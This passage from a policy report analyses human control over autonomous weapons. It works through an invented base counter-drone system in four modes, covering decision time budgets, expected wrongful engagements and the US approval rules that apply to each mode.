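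Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one must pursue it elsewhere. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". It is a step forward in that the experts can now draft an instrument, whereas before they only prepared its elements. But in 2028 any party can still block the text or stop it from becoming legally binding. Supporters could instead write a treaty among themselves, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would be quicker and could be stricter, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

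### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included that in a written statement.

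In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrow but clear. Bessent's version refers to human "involvement" in military decisions, which could mean that an officer approves each target or that a commander signed a mandate the day before. Officials could not use it to decide whether to approve a new weapon.

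## Applying the steps to a counter-drone system in four modes

To approve a particular weapon, officials need details such as how many seconds its crew has to respond and what else flies nearby. The system in this example is invented, and so are its figures unless a source is named. It guards a desert base where 400 people live and work. A radar and cameras track every object in the air, software labels each one as a hostile drone or something else, and a launcher fires small interceptors that explode beside their targets. A switch selects one of four modes. In *warning mode*, the system only raises an alarm. In *approval mode*, it fires when an officer approves a target. In *veto mode*, it fires unless an officer stops it. In *automatic mode*, it fires and nobody can stop it in time.

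Because the switch includes automatic mode, the whole system counts as unsupervised. A base that never expects to need that mode should order the system without it.

### How many seconds the officer has

The radar detects drones at 3,000 metres, and the interceptors must hit them at least 500 metres from the base. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover the 2,500 metres in between. Processing takes 10 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight another 10, which leaves a time budget of 30 seconds for human decisions. At 8 seconds per decision, one officer can judge at most three drones in that time.

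| Drone speed | Time budget | Decisions per officer | Can automatic fire work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 105 s | 13 | Yes |
| 50 m/s | 30 s | 3 | Yes |
| 63 m/s | 20 s | 2 | Yes |
| 100 m/s | 5 s | 0 | Yes |
| 150 m/s | −3 s | 0 | No |

At 150 metres per second the budget is negative, so approval cannot work. Automatic fire cannot work either, because processing and the interceptor's flight take 20 seconds. The drone flies the full 3,000 metres in that time, so the interceptor would meet it over the base. Delegating more to the software does not solve this. The radar would have to detect the drone at 3,500 metres for automatic fire to succeed, and at 4,700 metres to leave time for one human decision. A faster interceptor would also help.

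The figure of 50 metres per second is realistic. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* summarises a June 2026 handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. In the handbook, small drones fly at roughly 9 to 20 metres per second, medium ones, such as Iran's Shahed-136, fly at 31 to 63, and large ones reach about 134. A speed of 150 is above all three classes, though the higher published estimates for jet-powered Shaheds are close to that.

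The detection range, the interceptor's flight time and the eight-second decision are harder to check because they depend on the equipment, the site and the crew. A base has to measure them itself, and in every direction, because hills, buildings and weather distort radar readings. If a ridge to the north cuts the detection range to 2,000 metres, the budget on that side falls to 10 seconds, which is enough for one decision.

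### Ten wrongful engagements

The software mislabels 0.1 percent of friendly and civilian aircraft as hostile drones. Over 10,000 *tracks* of such aircraft (a track is the radar's record of one flight), the expected number of errors is 10 (10,000 × 0.001). In automatic mode, the base should therefore expect ten wrongful engagements, possibly including some against aircraft with people on board.

How much an officer reduces that number depends on the mode. If the officer is distracted 20% of the time and otherwise catches 90% of errors, 0.8 of the ten errors get through in approval mode and 2.8 in veto mode.

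The base can also limit how many aircraft are exposed to the error. If 30 friendly or civilian aircraft pass each day, the base will record 10,000 tracks in about eleven months. Unlocking automatic mode for only 80 hours in that period exposes about 100 of them and reduces the expected number of wrongful engagements to 0.1. With the mode always on, the software would need an error rate a hundred times lower to achieve the same result.

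Engineers can gather much of the evidence for the other modes in warning mode by recording which objects the software would have fired at. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, 3,000 friendly tracks without an error support a claim that the error rate is at most 0.1 percent, and this base collects that many tracks in 100 days. This evidence is weaker if the tracks come from the same few helicopters, and it does not show how many hostile drones the software misses.

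### Warning mode

In warning mode the system is advisory. Its mandate defines what should trigger an alarm, such as any object without a friendly transponder signal that is heading for the base below 500 metres. The mandate also forbids the software to label a drone "unarmed", because the sensors cannot establish that. No technician working alone can edit the stored drone profiles. The main built-in limit is that the software has no cable or other connection to the launcher.

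Testers compare how well crews identify drones with and without the alarms. They also count false alarms, because a crew that hears fifty a night will start ignoring them. The officer on watch identifies the object and alerts the guards, who have their own weapons. Since the officer has only seconds to react, engineers should test the display as strictly as software that controls a weapon. If the base buys this mode without the launcher, the system is not a weapon and needs only ordinary purchasing approval.

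Warning mode is closest to the task force handbook's description of AI as a tool that sorts sensor data and flags anomalies but does not decide what to engage. The handbook also recounts an incident in which the problem was identifying the drones, which faster firing would not have helped with. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days, and the Air Force moved F-22 fighters away before officials could determine what the drones were or who was flying them.

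### Approval mode

In approval mode, the system is classed as operator-approved. The mandate requires the officer to see a live image and a steady track towards the base before approving a launch, and it limits the queue to three drones per officer. Each approval lapses as soon as the radar loses the track, or after ten seconds, in which time a drone can fly 500 metres. Only the officer on watch can release an interceptor, and a separate computer checks that each launch has a valid approval for the track being targeted.

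Testers have to measure the officer and the software together. They can send three drones at the base and include a friendly helicopter among the tracks. The weapon is semi-autonomous in this mode, so it needs tests and a legal review but no senior review.

*Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) shows an airman in Wyoming at a qualification shoot with the SMASH 2000L rifle sight, a real product of this kind. The shooter picks the drone and squeezes the trigger, and the sight releases the shot only when it is likely to hit.

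The weakness of approval mode is that the fourth drone gets through unless a second officer is on watch. Adding a second officer is usually better than switching to a more autonomous mode, because a person still checks every launch.

### Veto mode

In veto mode the system is operator-supervised, and the main advantage of this mode is that the officer can keep deciding while the interceptor is in the air. If an interceptor can break off until one second before it hits, the officer gains nine seconds. Against drones flying at 100 metres per second, approval mode leaves 5 seconds before launch, too few for one decision, but veto mode leaves 14. Against drones flying at 50 metres per second, the officer has 39 seconds instead of 30, enough for four drones instead of three. Some real interceptors, such as Anduril's Roadrunner, can fly back and land if they aren't needed.

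If the interceptor cannot break off, veto mode gains no time over approval mode. The only difference is then that the system lets drones that nobody has checked through in approval mode and fires at them in veto mode.

The mandate needs exact tests for what counts as a target, which are harder to write than those for a ship's gun. The gun can pick out a missile by its speed, but a Shahed flies about as fast as a light aircraft or a helicopter. The base therefore has to combine several signs, such as a silent transponder, a height below 500 metres and a position outside the base's flight corridors. The base commander unlocks the mode for one watch, and anyone in the control room can stop it with a button wired directly to the launcher. The software may have at most four unchecked drones per supervisor. Testers record the software's error rate and how long supervisors take to stop a launch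 when four drones arrive together.

The approval route depends on what the drones are doing. The Department of Defense directive exempts supervised weapons that defend a staffed base from senior review, but only against time-critical or saturation attacks. US policy on when commanders may act is broader. Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the renamed Department of Defense, describes a December 2025 memorandum that counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat. A commander may therefore have authority to bring down a lone drone that is filming the runway. But that is neither a time-critical nor a saturation attack, so firing at the drone in veto mode would fall outside the exemption. The base should switch to approval mode, where the delay would do little harm because the drone is not about to hit anything.

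### Automatic mode

In automatic mode, no one supervises the system. This mode might be useful if forty drones arrived together, since five supervisors in veto mode could check only twenty. The mandate has to be complete before anyone unlocks the mode. The mandate requires the base's own aircraft to be on the ground and the civil authorities to have closed the airspace, and it ends after 30 minutes. Two people unlock the mode with separate credentials.

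Built-in limits on sector, height, time and the number of interceptors replace the officer's control in the other modes. Another lock blocks any launch at an object with a friendly transponder signal, though a damaged aircraft may not send one. Trials must cover all weather and light conditions in which the commander may unlock the mode. People judge beforehand whether the mandate would still be acceptable if the software made its worst likely mistake. The exemption for supervised weapons does not apply, so the system needs senior review.

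American officials have been reluctant to go this far. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) quotes Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office as saying "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". The article also raises the possibility that a swarm could one day require faster decisions than one person can make. The 2026 handbook leaves more room for autonomy in combat zones than at home, so a base under mass attack abroad has a better case for automatic mode than one in Virginia.

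| | Warning | Approval | Veto | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Advisory | Operator-approved | Operator-supervised | Unsupervised |
| Mandate | What deserves an alarm | What the officer must see; three drones per officer | Exact target tests; four drones per supervisor | Exact target tests; empty airspace; 30 minutes |
| Access | Nobody edits drone profiles alone | Only the officer on watch can release | Commander unlocks for one watch; anyone can stop | Two people unlock |
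| Built-in limits | No cable to the launcher | One valid approval per launch | Wired stop button; interceptors that break off | Locks on sector, height, time and number |
| Test evidence | Crew performance with and without alarms | Errors that officer and software both miss | Error rate and stopping times | Error rate in all permitted conditions |
| Person's task | Identify the object, alert the guards | Accept or reject each drone | Stop wrongful launches | Judge the mandate beforehand |
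| US approval | Ordinary purchasing, if bought without the launcher | Tests and legal review | The same, within the exemption | Senior review as well |
| Expected wrongful engagements in 10,000 tracks | None by the system | 0.8 | 2.8 | 10 |

### The counter-drone guidance of autumn 2026

Defence Secretary Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) lists four barriers the memo targets: permission to run software on military networks, radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If any approving authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Senior review is not among the four barriers, so automatic mode would apparently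 still need it.

The memo encourages interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where testing shows low or manageable risk. This suits a system with four modes, because officials can approve them one at a time. The 30-day limit is too short for the more autonomous modes. In 30 days the example base records 900 friendly tracks, and even a perfect record could only support a claim that the error rate is at most 0.33 percent, or 33 errors in 10,000 tracks. That might justify warning mode and a trial of approval mode, but not veto mode.

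Sharing evidence between bases would help. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that, under the memo, the task force keeps a common store of technical data and hazard assessments. Four similar bases with the same software could together collect 3,000 friendly tracks in 25 days, and the tracks would vary more than those from one site. According to Vincent, the corrected version of 5 November mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews.

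The September memo does not change the rules for operating these weapons. Under the December 2025 policy, commanders may act beyond the base's fence, and the Pentagon deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases. Broad criteria are reasonable for approval mode, because an officer can weigh the policy's "totality of circumstances". Software cannot do this, so a commander who wants to use veto or automatic mode has to turn those criteria into exact limits on height, direction and distance. A pocket guide that the task force published in September 2026 is meant to help crews turn doctrine into repeatable tactics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US task force publishes counter-UAS tactical reference guide*, but the limits still depend on what flies near each base.

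### People as targets

Veto mode is exempt from senior review only when its targets are equipment. If the base also wants to fire at people who launch drones from outside the fence, veto mode needs that review, just as automatic mode does. The base's sensors cannot reliably tell a drone pilot from a birdwatcher holding binoculars, or recognise a surrender.

The sensible change is to allow fire at people only in approval mode and to build a lock that prevents it in the other modes. The officer also needs more than eight seconds to decide. A person standing 800 metres away is rarely as urgent a threat as an approaching drone, so the base can usually wait or send a patrol.

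### A civilian airport nearby

If a neighboring airport handles 400 flights a day, 10,000 civilian tracks pass the base in 25 days instead of eleven months. At the same error rate, veto mode would produce an expected 2.8 wrongful engagements in that time. The real rate for airliners may be far lower, since they are large and follow published routes, but the base has to confirm this with local trials. Until then, it should use approval mode, with a lock that keeps interceptors out of the approach path.

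Jammers also become riskier, because they can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. Five US departments signed an agreement on such risks in November 2026. According to the press release that Vincent quotes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will quickly assess the safety of proposed systems and suggest ways to reduce the danger. It can also restrict the airspace if it wants further protection. The release does not mention a power to veto the weapon, and the agencies have not published the agreement.

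Closing the airspace protects passengers, but according to the task force's handbook, a drone meant to disrupt can succeed merely by forcing a closure. The base and the airport should therefore agree in advance on which threats justify one. Hegseth said that operations on the southern border had shown that lasers and other new defences can work safely alongside civil aviation, but using them safely near a busy approach path is harder than along most of that border.

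### Jamming

If an enemy jammer cuts the radio link to interceptors in flight, the officer can still stop a launch but cannot call an interceptor back, so veto mode loses its extra nine seconds. Against drones at 50 metres per second, 30 seconds remain and the mode is still supervised, but its limit drops from four drones to three. At 100 metres per second, only 5 seconds remain and the mode becomes unsupervised.

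The software should therefore apply the lower limit as soon as the link fails, and require approval for any drone too fast for a supervisor to check. Some drones would get through, and if the commander cannot accept that, the base must have automatic mode in place, with the senior review and mandate it requires, before the attack starts. The link between the control room and the launcher is easier to protect because the base can use a buried cable.

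The base's own jammers cannot replace interceptors either. In an October 2025 exercise in Florida, some of the attacking drones were controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so they had no radio control link to jam. The exercise also showed that jammers can have limited range and that drones can be difficult to catch with nets.

### A software update

If the supplier retrains the recognition software to detect a new type of drone, the base can keep the old version in veto mode and try the new one in warning mode. Meanwhile, engineers replay the recorded tracks through the new version and hold trials for whatever has changed.

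Under the September memo, the armed services do not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This avoids unnecessary reviews when a second base buys identical equipment. The rule is harder to apply to updates, because nobody knows whether a change creates a new risk until someone has tested it. Updates should therefore be tested before the services decide whether a new review is needed.

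An update of a few lines of code could also change who decides, for example by making the system switch from veto to automatic mode when it loses contact with the control room. Under the Department of Defense directive, testers must look for new operating states after each change, and a change in how the system moves between states may require new operational trials of the whole system. If the earlier approval covered only supervised use, the update also needs senior review.

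### Offensive use

The same interceptors could fly 15 kilometres to attack the drones' launch site. Veto mode would then lose its exemption, which covers only local defence. The time budget would also no longer justify delegation. Officers can spend an hour deciding whether to attack a fixed workshop, and even if the launch site is a lorry that will drive off in ten minutes, they have far longer than the 30 seconds they had for a drone.

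The mandate changes most. At the base, the commander knows the local flight paths and which areas are empty. There may be a farm at the launch site, however, and the base's radar cannot show whether anyone is at home. The force therefore needs recent images, a check on the expected civilian harm, and an interceptor that breaks off if its picture no longer matches the one the officer approved. Approval mode is the right default. The trials at the base provide little evidence of how well the software recognises lorries.
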